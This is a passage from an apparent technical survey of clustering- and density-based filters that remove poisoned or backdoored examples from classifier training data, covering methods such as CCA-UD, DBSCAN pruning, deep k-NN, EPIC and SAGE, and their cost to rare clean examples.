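In symbols, let f(x) be the network's representation of example x, and let g be the part of the network that turns a representation into a class. For cluster C in class i, the deviation is

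β = average of f(x) over C − average of f(x) over the verified examples of class i.

The misclassification ratio is the share of verified examples x from other classes for which

g(max(0, f(x) + β)) = i.

The maximum replaces negative values with zero, because the representations in these networks contain no negative numbers. The filter removes the cluster if the ratio is at least 1 − θ. Guo and colleagues choose θ so that the filter wrongly removes about 5% of verified examples.

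Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, and represents each image as three numbers (a, b, t). The first two measure how much the image resembles A and B, and t measures the trigger. The network's score for A is a, its score for B is b + 2t, and it predicts the class with the higher score. A typical clean image of A is (4, 1, 0), and a typical clean image of B is (1, 4, 0). The table shows the test applied to two clusters from class B.

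| Cluster | Average representation | Deviation | Clean image of A plus deviation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but clean | (1, 5, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | A |
| Clean-label poison | (1, 4, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (4, 1, 3) | B |

The clean cluster's deviation leaves the prediction unchanged, but the poisoned cluster's deviation contains only the trigger, which changes the prediction to B. This test works even though the poisoned examples are correctly labeled, and it doesn't flag a clean class just for splitting into many clusters.

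Poison with false labels is harder to isolate, because its deviation also includes features of the images' true class. In this example, pictures of A that carry the trigger and the label "B" have an average of (4, 1, 3). The network assigns them to B, so the backdoor works. But their deviation is (3, −3, 3), and adding it to a clean image of A gives (7, 0, 3) after negative values are set to zero. The scores are now 7 for A and 6 for B, so the prediction doesn't change and the test misses the poison.

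Real networks seem to respond to triggers strongly enough that this is uncommon. Across three attacks on CIFAR-10, including one that took all its poison from a single class, CCA-UD found an average of 99.6% of the poison and removed 0.2% of the clean images in the poisoned class. The next table gives its results for other datasets, at the lowest and highest poisoned fractions for which figures were reported.

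| Dataset and trigger | Labels | Lowest fraction | Poison found | Highest fraction | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small patch | false | 2.5% | 91% | 55% | 100% |
| MNIST, brightness ramp | false | 3.5% | 87% | 55% | 100% |
| MNIST, small patch | correct | 6.9% | 95% | 45% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs, wave pattern | false | 5% | 95% | 55% | 99.9% |
| Clothing, brightness ramp | correct | 6.9% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

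The fractions are shares of the poisoned class, and the results include only attacks that planted a backdoor. At the lowest fraction, only three of ten clean-label attacks on MNIST succeeded.

In all these tests, CCA-UD also removed about 5% to 6% of the clean examples in the poisoned class. When poison is rare, most of what it removes is therefore clean, even if it catches nearly all the poison. If 2.5% of an MNIST class is poisoned, the class has about 154 poisoned images and 6,000 clean ones. CCA-UD would remove about 140 of the poisoned images and 306 of the clean ones, for an F1 score of about 0.47. It would also remove about 5% of every other class, though losing these clean images may do little harm to a digit classifier.

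The method also removes all of DBSCAN's noise points without testing them, although UMAP can distort the distances that make a point look isolated. Guo and colleagues report that their settings usually produce very few noise points.

### Comparing clusters with trusted ones

Both activation clustering and CCA-UD need a neural network's internal representation. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter meant to protect other classifiers too, such as the decision-tree ensembles common in computer security. The filter is also meant to work without verified clean data, because having experts check network traffic or software is expensive.

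The main test used CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic that includes traffic from a botnet, a group of computers under an attacker's control. The classifier labels each 30-second window of traffic as benign or malicious. The attacker adds a trigger to some benign traffic, which keeps its correct label, so that the classifier will later label malicious traffic containing the same trigger as benign.

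In a 2025 revision of the paper, Severi and colleagues tried activation clustering on this data with a small neural network. It never found the poison when 0.1% to 5% of the data was poisoned. The clusters it flagged had only 20 to 100 points, while the attack at 5% used 7,152. When the spectral method of Tran and colleagues removed 1,000 points from the data at 5%, an average of 54 were poisoned, close to the 50 expected from random removal. Severi and colleagues suggest that small networks like this one don't form the same clear structure as the image networks these methods were designed for.

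Their own filter relies on two assumptions about the attack. The poison is all in the benign class, since the attacker can't change labels, and it alters features that matter to the classifier, since a trigger in unimportant features would have little effect. The filter works as follows:

1. Train a decision tree and use it to rank the features by importance. Keep the top few (4 of about 1,100 for network traffic).
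2. Cluster the examples labelled benign with OPTICS, using only these features.
3. Trust the largest cluster. Train a model on it and all the examples labelled malicious.
4. Calculate the model's average loss on each remaining cluster.
5. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the trusted data, and train the model again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the trusted data includes 80% of the clusters. Treat the rest as suspect.

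The loss measures how poorly the model's prediction matches an example's label. If an example is labeled benign, the loss is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, when the model gives it a 99% chance of being benign, and about 3 when the model gives it a 5% chance. A model that has never seen the trigger hasn't learned to associate it with benign traffic, so a poisoned cluster should have a high loss. Adding clusters gradually lets the model learn less common kinds of benign traffic before it is used to score the most unusual ones.

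Size still matters in this method, because the first cluster is chosen by size and the method relies on it being clean. But a small cluster can also be accepted if it resembles data that has already been accepted. The stopping point is more arbitrary, because it always leaves a fifth of the clusters marked as suspect, even if the dataset contains no poison.

A fixed stopping point also gives the attacker a way to protect the poison. Suppose there are 700 clusters, so the filter flags the last 140. If the attacker adds 200 clusters of junk with even higher losses than the poison, the filter flags 180 clusters, all of them junk, and treats the poison as clean. Severi and colleagues recognise this weakness but point out that the attacker would have to modify the training set extensively, which would make the attack easier to notice.

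### Discarding or overwriting the suspect clusters

The defender can discard the suspect clusters or try to repair them and keep their useful information. Severi and colleagues tested a repair that overwrites the most important features of each suspect example with values drawn at random from the trusted data. This should destroy the trigger and leave the other features intact.

The table compares the two approaches for a botnet detector made of decision trees. Attack success is the share of malicious traffic that the trigger disguises as benign, among traffic that a clean model would catch. F1 measures how well the finished detector recognises botnet traffic in clean test data, not how well the filter works.

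| Poisoned fraction | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, discard | F1, discard | Attack success, overwrite | F1, overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 86% | 0% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 6.45% | 95% | 11% | 93% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.15% | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| 2% | 86% | 0% | 87% | 9% | 93% |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 97% | 11% | 95% |

Severi and colleagues describe overwriting as trading some protection for a more accurate detector. The average F1 rises from about 92% to 93%, but the gain comes entirely from the rows for 0.1% and 2%. In the other three rows, discarding gives both better protection and a higher F1. Overwriting seems mainly to prevent the occasional large drop in F1 when the discarded clusters contain something the detector needs.

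Overwriting was much less useful on EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs for training malware detectors. With 2% poison, attack success was 59% without a filter, 21% after discarding and 68% after overwriting. These figures average only two runs for each of two attacks, so the increase after overwriting may be chance, but the results show little sign that it helped. The detector's F1 was about 98% with either approach.

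Severi and colleagues also tried a more selective method, which flags clusters whose loss changed by an unusual amount after the model trained on them. On malware, discarding the flagged clusters limited attack success to 6–7% for the two stronger attacks. On botnet traffic, it raised the detector's F1 to about 97%, but attack success reached 53% at one poisoned fraction. Discarding a fixed share of clusters removes more clean data but protects the botnet detector more reliably.

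All the botnet results so far involve a conspicuous trigger. In another version of the attack, a statistical model of the traffic generates trigger values that resemble benign data. Between 31% and 65% of this disguised poison reached the trusted set, compared with less than 3% of the conspicuous poison. However, the disguised attack is weaker, with a success rate of 30% to 62% when there is no filter.

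The filter worked poorly with a neural network, even against the conspicuous trigger. Between 11% and 32% of the poison reached the trusted set, and the detector's F1 was only 46% to 65%. The type of model doesn't affect the clustering step, but it does affect the losses that the filter uses to choose which clusters to trust.

If the poison has false labels, the defender can correct them instead of discarding the examples. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned digits their true labels and continued training the same network on them. This removed the backdoor after 14 passes through the repaired examples, while training a new network took 80 passes through the full dataset. Relabeling doesn't work on clean-label poison because its labels are already correct.

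### When the poison is the tighter group

A cluster's compactness can be a better sign of poisoning than its size. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) collects unusually high or low activations from all of a network's hidden layers, divides the whole dataset into two clusters, and treats the more stable one as poison. Stability is the difference between the density at which a cluster first appears and the density at which it breaks into smaller ones, so a cluster that appears at a density of 2 and breaks up at 10 has a stability of 8. Poisoned examples share the features of a trigger, so they should stay together over a wider range of densities.

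FLARE examines all classes together because some attacks don't have a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, for example, triggered images from each class carry the label of the next class. Hou and colleagues found that the layer in which the poison separates from clean data varies with the attack, so they use every layer.

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. They expect malicious updates to be tightly grouped because the attackers coordinate, and honest ones to be spread out because the clients have different data. This reverses the usual assumption that isolated points are suspect. Their filter runs DBSCAN on the updates, uses a few clients known to be honest to identify the good cluster, and then rechecks whether any noise points belong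 in it. With up to 60% of clients malicious, the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 80% and 82%, compared with 17% or less for a defence that accepted the larger of two k-means clusters.

### When a small cluster is evidence of poison

A cluster's small size is good evidence of poisoning only if the clean examples of a class normally form one cluster and the attacker can't supply most of the class. The defender can check the first condition by clustering trusted examples in the same representation, if enough are available. The second condition depends on who supplied the examples of that class.

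The algorithm must also be able to leave a clean class as a single cluster. K-means with two clusters always splits the class, so the existence of a smaller cluster isn't evidence of poisoning, and even a 30/70 split can occur in clean data. A small cluster from DBSCAN is stronger evidence because it indicates a gap in the data at the chosen radius.

In many datasets, clean examples form too many clusters for size to show which are poisoned. In one of the botnet experiments, Severi and colleagues found about 700 clusters of traffic labelled benign, and almost all of them were small enough to look suspicious. They ranked the clusters by loss under a model trained on the largest cluster and the malicious examples. Of the 20 clusters with the highest loss, only one was poisoned.

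In such cases, a small cluster is a reason to look more closely, which can be quick because the defender can inspect the whole group at once. Chen and colleagues poisoned a set of film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. Activation clustering put 479 reviews in the smaller cluster. An automatic summary of the cluster's main topics included the signature and words such as "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. Someone who then read a few of the reviews could see that the labels were wrong.

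## Poison that lies among clean data

All the filters described so far need a gap between poisoned and clean examples. Without one, a better radius or a better rule for judging clusters won't help. Under DBSCAN's definitions, the gap can be missing in three ways, each of which breaks a condition of the theorem by Ding and colleagues.

### What the definitions allow

DBSCAN never labels a poisoned point as noise if a clean core point lies within the radius, however much the poisoned point changes the model. Suppose one class has clean examples at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, as in the earlier example, and the other class has clean examples from 2.0 to 2.9. An SVM puts the boundary halfway between 0.9 and 2.0, at 1.45. An injected point at 0.42 with the first class's label leaves the boundary where it is, while one at 1.04 moves it to 1.52. With a radius of 0.15 and a minPts of 3, DBSCAN keeps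 either point, because it considers only the distances between points. The theorem doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that all poison is farther than the radius from the clean region.

Poisoned points also count towards density. The clean point at 0.9 at first has two points in its neighbourhood, including itself, so it is a border point. The injected point at 1.04 adds a third and makes 0.9 a core point, which is the only reason DBSCAN keeps the injected point. A large enough group of poisoned points is dense without any clean neighbours. The largest-cluster rule is sure to remove such a group only if poison is in the minority, as the theorem requires. The theorem also requires plenty of clean data. With less of it, the defender has to use a larger radius or a lower minPts to keep the clean points together, and then fewer poisoned points are enough to count as dense.

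Finally, density connection passes from neighbour to neighbour, with no limit on the total distance. The clean points at 0 and 0.9 are six radii apart but belong to the same cluster. The theorem relies on this to keep the clean data together, but DBSCAN connects points whether or not they are clean. In the example above, a single injected point can move the boundary by at most 0.075, half the radius. If poisoned points connect to one another, that limit no longer applies, and a point far from any clean example can belong to the main cluster. The separation condition fails here too, even if only one poisoned point lies close to the clean data.

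### A defence that shifts the points

In a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) studied this weakness in detectors that use DBSCAN to flag unusual events. The attacker wants the detector to accept one malicious event, such as a fraudulent card payment, as part of the normal cluster. In tests on network attacks, card fraud and other data, poisoning about 5% of the training data raised the attacker's average chance of success from 0 to 80%. The false alarm rate never rose, so a defender who watched only that rate would not have noticed the attack. The rate usually fell, because the growing cluster also absorbed normal points that the detector had previously flagged.

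Bhargava's defence shifts the points by small random amounts and checks whether they still belong to the cluster. A normal point usually has many neighbours, so a small shift rarely disconnects it, but a malicious point that depends on a narrow band of poison is more likely to be disconnected. Shifts of about 11% on average exposed the malicious points but also caused more false alarms in most of the tests.

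| Data | False alarms before the attack | False alarms with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid measurements | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Card payments | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Yahoo anomaly data | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| KDD Cup network traffic, "teardrop" attack | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| CICIDS2017 network traffic | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The last dataset needed the largest shift, 30%. An increase from 4 to 50 false alarms per thousand normal events could make an intrusion detector very tiresome to use. At the same error rate, a filter that cleans training data would lose 5% of the clean examples, which may be acceptable. However, the thesis measures whether the malicious point lost its place in the cluster, not how much poison a filter would remove.

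Reducing the radius would also make the attack harder, but Bhargava notes that it would cause more false alarms. Bhargava concludes that DBSCAN is vulnerable mainly because it relies only on distances between points.

### How much harm can nearby poison do?

These limits would matter less if poison that resembles clean data had little effect on the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes this assumption as the intuition behind sanitization. If it holds, an attacker has to use points that look different, which the filter can remove.

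A year earlier, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had worked out how to test this idea. They calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage from any poison that passes a given filter. Their filter combines the distance and slab filters described earlier, which both discard points too far from the centre of their class. The argument for an SVM goes as follows:

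1. With enough data, the model's average loss on new examples is close to its average loss on the clean training examples.
2. The hinge loss is never negative, so including the poison that passes the filter can only increase the total loss.
3. Training minimises this total, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other model the defender could have chosen.
4. For any such model, each poisoned point adds at most the model's largest loss on any point the filter allows.

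If p is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, then for every model w

average loss after poisoning ≤ average clean loss of w + p × largest loss of w on an allowed point.

The argument also assumes that the filter doesn't remove clean points needed to train a good model. The limit holds for every model w, so the defender can search for the one that makes it lowest. Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any allowed point. Poison equal to 30% of the clean data can then raise the average loss to at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the error rate can't exceed about 8%.

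The search also produces a set of poisoned points that often does almost as much damage as the limit allows. The table shows the highest error rates Steinhardt and colleagues found when the filter used the true class centres.

| Dataset | Features | Poison, as a share of clean data | Error without poison | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% |
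| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% |

Poison lost most of its effect on the two image datasets, but not on the film reviews. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the many irrelevant words in the reviews, which give an attacker more room to place poison within the filter's limits without making the two classes easier to separate.

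In practice, a defender doesn't know the true centres and has to estimate them from the suspect data. If 1,000 clean examples average 0 and an attacker adds 300 that average 10, the combined average moves to 2.3. The filter then measures distance from the wrong place and may accept points it would otherwise reject. Adding only 50 such points moves the average to about 0.5. Similarly, in the experiments, both image datasets remained safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the error rate reached 40% for the digits and 22% for the dogs and fish.

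*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by applying the same two distance rules with centres from an initial clean dataset that the attacker can't change.

DBSCAN estimates density from the suspect data, so poisoned points can affect the result even though there is no centre for them to move. Choosing the radius and minPts on clean data doesn't prevent this, because poisoned points still count as neighbours when the filter runs. A stricter version would accept a new point only if it lay within the radius of a core point from trusted data.

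Steinhardt and colleagues didn't study such a filter, but their argument extends to it. Every allowed point would lie within the radius, r, of a trusted core point with the same label. For a linear SVM with weights w, moving a point by r changes its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖. The largest loss on an allowed point is therefore no more than

largest loss on a trusted core point + r‖w‖.

Half the width of the SVM's margin is 1/‖w‖, so r‖w‖ is the radius divided by half the margin's width. Suppose p is 5%, the average clean loss is 0.02, every core point has zero loss, and the radius is a quarter of the margin's width. Then r‖w‖ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.045, or an error rate of 4.5%. Now suppose the classes overlap, so that the average clean loss is 0.2 and one core point has a loss of 4. If the radius equals the margin's full width, r‖w‖ is 2 and the limit is 0.2 + 0.05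 × (4 + 2) = 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Staying close to clean data restricts an attacker only if the classes are well separated and the radius is small compared with the gap between them.

Even a low limit applies only to the average error, which targeted attacks and backdoors barely affect.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Koh and colleagues found that when attackers took five common filters into account, 3% poison raised a linear SVM's error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The filters work only if poisoned points look unusual, and these did not. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters had little effect in the same tests. A filter can therefore look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only against attackers who don't expect it. DBSCAN was not one of the five filters. Ding and colleagues later tested it with the MIN-MAX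 attack from this study, but they did not adapt the attack to DBSCAN.

Backdoor filters similarly assume that poisoned images separate from clean ones in a network's internal representation. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, the best of four filters removed 96% to 100% of six earlier kinds of poison but at most 7% of two kinds that did not separate this way. After filtering and retraining, those two backdoors still worked 69% and 95% of the time.

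However, Qi and colleagues did find some difference between the poisoned and clean images when they fitted a boundary using information about which images were poisoned. The filters didn't have this information, so they couldn't identify which small difference mattered.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored examples without any assumptions is an ill-defined task. Every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and when poisoned examples are not isolated from clean ones, a different assumption may still hold.

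### Comparing labels with neighbours

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) defend against targeted attacks in which a person would still recognise a poisoned image as, say, a frog, but a network represents it much like an aeroplane. They assume that a poisoned image's label will disagree with its neighbours' labels. For each training image, their method finds the k nearest images in the network's last hidden layer and removes the training image if its label isn't the most common one among them.

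A density filter that ignored labels might keep such a frog, because it has plenty of aeroplanes around it. Deep k-NN removes the frog because its label differs from those of its neighbours. Curie also checks for labels that disagree with their surroundings, but deep k-NN doesn't need DBSCAN to form a cluster first.

Poisoned images can be neighbours of one another, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to more than twice their number. With 50 poisoned images and a k of 101, a poisoned image can have at most 49 poisoned neighbours. If the other 52 or more are aeroplanes, the majority label is aeroplane, not frog. The defender needs only a rough upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and k can be larger than necessary if each class has many examples.

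In a test on CIFAR-10 with a k of 5,000, deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. A filter that removed the images farthest from their class centre found 395 of the poisoned images. The test conditions were favourable, since the researchers had trained the network on clean data alone and counted only poison sets that worked without a defence. Deep k-NN also can't catch poison that stays among clean images with the same label.

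### Looking for isolated gradients

EPIC, the method in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), uses each example's gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model. A poisoned example has to push the parameters in an unusual direction to affect the prediction for a particular target. According to the paper, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their class early in training and become isolated.

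EPIC groups the gradients with k-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses actual examples as the centres of its groups, and drops isolated examples as training continues. It still uses isolation as a sign of poisoning, but measures it by an example's effect on the model. A poisoned image can have many neighbours in an ordinary representation and still have an isolated gradient. In the paper's tests, dropping the examples with the highest loss instead removed more clean data and failed to eliminate the effective poisons.

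### What a few verified examples add

Deep k-NN and EPIC don't need anyone to identify poison in advance. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has already confirmed that a few examples are poisoned and a few are clean. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, this verified set contains 22 of the 50,000 training images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

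Training a classifier on 22 images would lead to severe overfitting, so SAGE learns to compare images on a separate dataset and uses the verified set only for reference:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, to represent images of the same class similarly.
2. Use this network, without further training, to represent every image in the suspect dataset.
3. Compare each image with all the verified ones.
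4. Remove it if its weighted similarity to the verified poison is at least as great as its weighted similarity to the verified clean images.

If s is the cosine similarity between the image and a verified example, that example gets a weight of exp(τs). The estimated probability that the image is poisoned is

sum of the weights of the verified poisons / sum of all the weights,

and SAGE removes the image if this is 0.5 or more. The number τ, which the network learns on CIFAR-100, determines how much the closest examples dominate. The network also learns its representation by making predictions with this same weighting, using class labels instead of poison labels.

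Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to all 20 verified clean images and 0.5 to both poisons, and τ is 13. Each poison then gets about 13.5 times the weight of each clean image, so the estimated probability is 27/(27 + 20), or about 0.57, and SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.4, the probability would be about 0.27 and SAGE would keep it. The paper's appendix reports a τ of about 13 in one comparison and 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. At 3.5, SAGE would remove the image only if its similarity to the poisons exceeded its similarity to the clean images by about 0.65, compared with 0.18 at 13.

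Han and colleagues tested three kinds of targeted attack that leave labels correct. Each dataset contained 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the total. The ranges in the table cover three limits on how much the attacker could change an image.

| Attack and its success with no filter | Filter | Poison found, of 500 | Clean images removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 15–35% | SAGE | 490–497 | 272–506 | 0% |
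| | Deep k-NN | 34–115 | about 187 | 0–10% |
| | EPIC | 374–454 | about 8,800 | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope, 95–100% | SAGE | 496–500 | 336–358 | 0% |
| | Deep k-NN | 65–219 | about 187 | 0–20% |
| | EPIC | 427–481 | about 8,800 | 0–15% |
| Gradient matching, 75–100% | SAGE | 480–496 | 331–417 | 0–5% |
| | Deep k-NN | 19–56 | about 186 | 5–10% |
| | EPIC | 57–60 | 19,300–20,100 | 5–10% |

SAGE's F1 score was between 0.65 and 0.78. Deep k-NN's never exceeded 0.49, and EPIC's was always below 0.1 because it removed so much clean data. The differences in attack success are less conclusive because each figure comes from 20 trials, so 5% is a single successful attack.

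Deep k-NN stopped most attacks while leaving most of the poison in place, perhaps because the few poisoned images it removed were the most effective ones. A poisoned image that has barely moved towards the target class would still match its neighbours' labels, so deep k-NN would keep it. EPIC's results for gradient matching are harder to explain. It removed about 12% of the poison but about 40% of the clean images, so removing the same number of images at random would have caught more poison. The attack still usually failed, possibly because EPIC removed the poisons it depended on or because training on so much less data disrupted it.

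In the gradient matching tests, accuracy fell from about 95% without a filter to about 90% with either SAGE or deep k-NN. Deep k-NN had removed less than 0.5% of the images, which seems far too few to cause such a drop, so some other difference in training may be responsible.

SAGE found less of the poison on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It removed 126 of 250 poisoned images and 61 clean ones, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%. Deep k-NN found about 78 of the poisoned images and reduced attack success to 20%. EPIC removed about 40,000 images without reducing attack success.

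DBSCAN pruning was also less effective against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. It cut their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%, with little loss of accuracy. FLARE, which treats the more stable of two clusters as poison, reduced success to 5–10%, but the resulting classifiers were only 46–55% accurate. Activation clustering stopped one backdoor and had almost no effect on the other three.

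### The cost of verification

The choice of verified clean images mattered more than their number. In a separate experiment, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean images covered every class equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers chose them at random. This is probably because an image from a class with no verified clean example may look more like a verified poison than like any of the verified clean images.

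The poisoned examples are harder to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that change an image's features but keep its correct label. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector with that miss rate would need to check about 1,400 randomly chosen images to find two. SAGE is therefore most useful when a forensic investigation has already uncovered part of an attack and the defender wants to find the rest.

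The clean part of the set can also contain mistakes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the poison makes up about 10% of one class. If the same inspector approved two images from that class, the chance that at least one was poisoned would be about one in six. If one was, SAGE would treat images that resembled it as clean. Han and colleagues assume that the verified labels are correct and leave the effect of such mistakes for future work.

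SAGE still depends on where examples lie in a representation, although it compares them with examples whose status is known. It assumes that the undiscovered poison resembles the verified poison, and that a network trained on everyday photographs can detect the resemblance. Han and colleagues say the network may fail to do so for data such as medical images. They did not test SAGE against an attacker who knew about it and tried to make the undiscovered poison differ from the verified poison.

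## Clean data that looks like poison

A density filter can also remove unusual clean examples by mistake. Rare examples have few neighbours, and a class with several distinct types forms several clusters, whereas the theorem by Ding and colleagues assumes that each class occupies one connected region.

Suppose a class has 900 examples of a common type, 100 clean examples of a rare type and 30 poisoned examples, and DBSCAN puts each group in its own cluster. The largest-cluster rule keeps the 900 and removes the other 130. This removes all the poison, but only 23% of the removed examples are poisoned, so the F1 score is 0.375. The class also loses every example of the rare type.

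The defender could instead keep every cluster above a minimum size. A minimum of 50 works here, but only because the groups happen to have these sizes.

| Rare clean type | Poisoned group | Result with a minimum size of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | no mistakes |
| 40 | 30 | loses the rare type |
| 100 | 60 | keeps the poison |
| 40 | 60 | loses the rare type and keeps the poison |

No minimum size works in the last row, because any that removes the poison also removes the smaller clean group. Severi and colleagues overwrote the suspect examples' most important features. Doing that here would keep the rare examples but could erase what makes them distinctive.

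### Using labels instead of size

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (2023), Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues ignore cluster size and check whether labels agree. Their dataset has 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes: ten command words, one class for silence and background noise, and one for other words, which makes up 63% of the data.

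In the main attack, the attacker adds a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings of other words and relabels them "left". This produces about 5,400 poisoned recordings, compared with 3,577 genuine ones of "left". A rule that kept only the largest cluster in that class could therefore keep the poison and discard the real word. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect recordings without using the labels, and use it to represent each recording.
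2. Cluster the recordings from all the classes together, using k-means.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster.
4. Remove every recording that has a different label from the most common one in its cluster.

With about 1,000 clusters, the filter removed 99.78% of the poison (99.57% according to a table in the paper) and 7.42% of the clean data. The attack's success rate fell from 99.75% to 1.72%.

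Thebaud and colleagues tried between 12 and 10,000 clusters. With very few clusters, each contains several words, and the filter removes all but the most common one. With 10,000, clusters average only about nine recordings, so a few poisoned recordings can form a majority. Increasing the number of clusters therefore kept more clean data but let more poison through. The results levelled off at around 1,000 clusters.

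A second round of clustering, in a space that separates the labels better, reduced the loss of clean data to 5.50%. But this version also removed 5.45% of the recordings when there was no poison, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.8%. The filter would therefore remove most of this clean data even without an attack. These recordings may sound more like another word than their own, perhaps because of unclear speech or an unusual accent.

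To save more clean data, the researchers tried removing recordings from only the most suspicious class, which reduced the loss of clean data to 0.26% in the main attack. But in another attack, the poison came from the much smaller class "no", which supplied about 313 poisoned recordings. The filter selected the wrong class, removed about 1,250 clean recordings from it and left all the poison in the training set. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 0.25% when the filter cleaned every class.

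Checking labels protects a rare type that has its own cluster, because its correct label is the most common one there. It also protects poison that has its own cluster, because the poison's label is the most common one there. This may explain why the filter removed only 0.02% of the poison when the clap was five times as loud. A loud clap could make the poisoned recordings, which all have the label "left", cluster with one another.

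### Why rare examples matter

If pruning removes 100 of 1,000 clean examples, those could be the only examples from which the model can learn about certain cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) describes each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. Data like this is called long-tailed. Some subpopulations will appear only once in the training set, and a learning algorithm can't distinguish a meaningless oddity from the only training example of a type that will appear again.

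Suppose 10% of all cases belong to 1,000 rare types, each of which accounts for one case in 10,000. A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 632 of these types. About 368 will appear once, 184 twice, and 80 three or more times. If each type is far from everything else and minPts is 3, DBSCAN labels as noise every example of a type that appears only once or twice.

If one example is enough to learn a type, a model trained on all the data can handle rare types that make up 6.3% of future cases. Removing the noise points lowers that figure to 0.8%, and the largest-cluster rule would lower it to zero. More data would give examples of these types more neighbours, but it would also bring in even rarer types that appear only once or twice.

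Experiments support the idea that such examples are useful. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated how much each training example affected a network's accuracy on each test example. It found that memorising unusual examples significantly improved accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

The benefit may extend beyond near-copies of the memorised examples. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved that memorising rare features can help a linear model classify combinations of them that never appeared in training. They saw a similar effect in neural networks trained on simple data, although it depended on the network's design.

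### What average accuracy hides

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), theories of long-tailed data assume that removing a rare subpopulation greatly reduces accuracy on the test cases that depend on it and leaves other cases unaffected. Average accuracy may then barely change. If the class in the first example is one of ten classes of equal size, and the model now misclassifies every case of the rare type, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

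*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with EPIC, the filter that drops examples with isolated gradients, on two image datasets with known rare groups. In CelebA, sorted into people with and without blond hair, the rarest group was blond men. In Waterbirds, it was water birds pictured on land. EPIC removed poison and the rarest group at similar rates, and the common groups at far lower rates.

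The next table compares ordinary EPIC with a version that cannot remove rare examples. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least well.

| Dataset and attack | Worst group, rare examples protected | Worst group, ordinary EPIC | Overall, rare examples protected | Overall, ordinary EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
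| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 14 points while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. The differences on Waterbirds are less certain because they are about as large as the variation between runs. Protecting the rare examples hardly affected security, since the CelebA backdoor worked less than 1% of the time either way. But the researchers could protect them only because they knew which examples belonged to the rare groups.

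The same study tested GEORGE, a method that tries to help rare groups by clustering each class and giving small clusters more weight. On Waterbirds, the smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poison and 93.4% of the rarest group. The largest-cluster rule would have discarded nearly all of both. GEORGE gave both more weight, which raised the backdoor's success rate from 0.4% to 15.8%. The attacker had given the poison the same class label as the rarest group, which probably made the two harder to separate.

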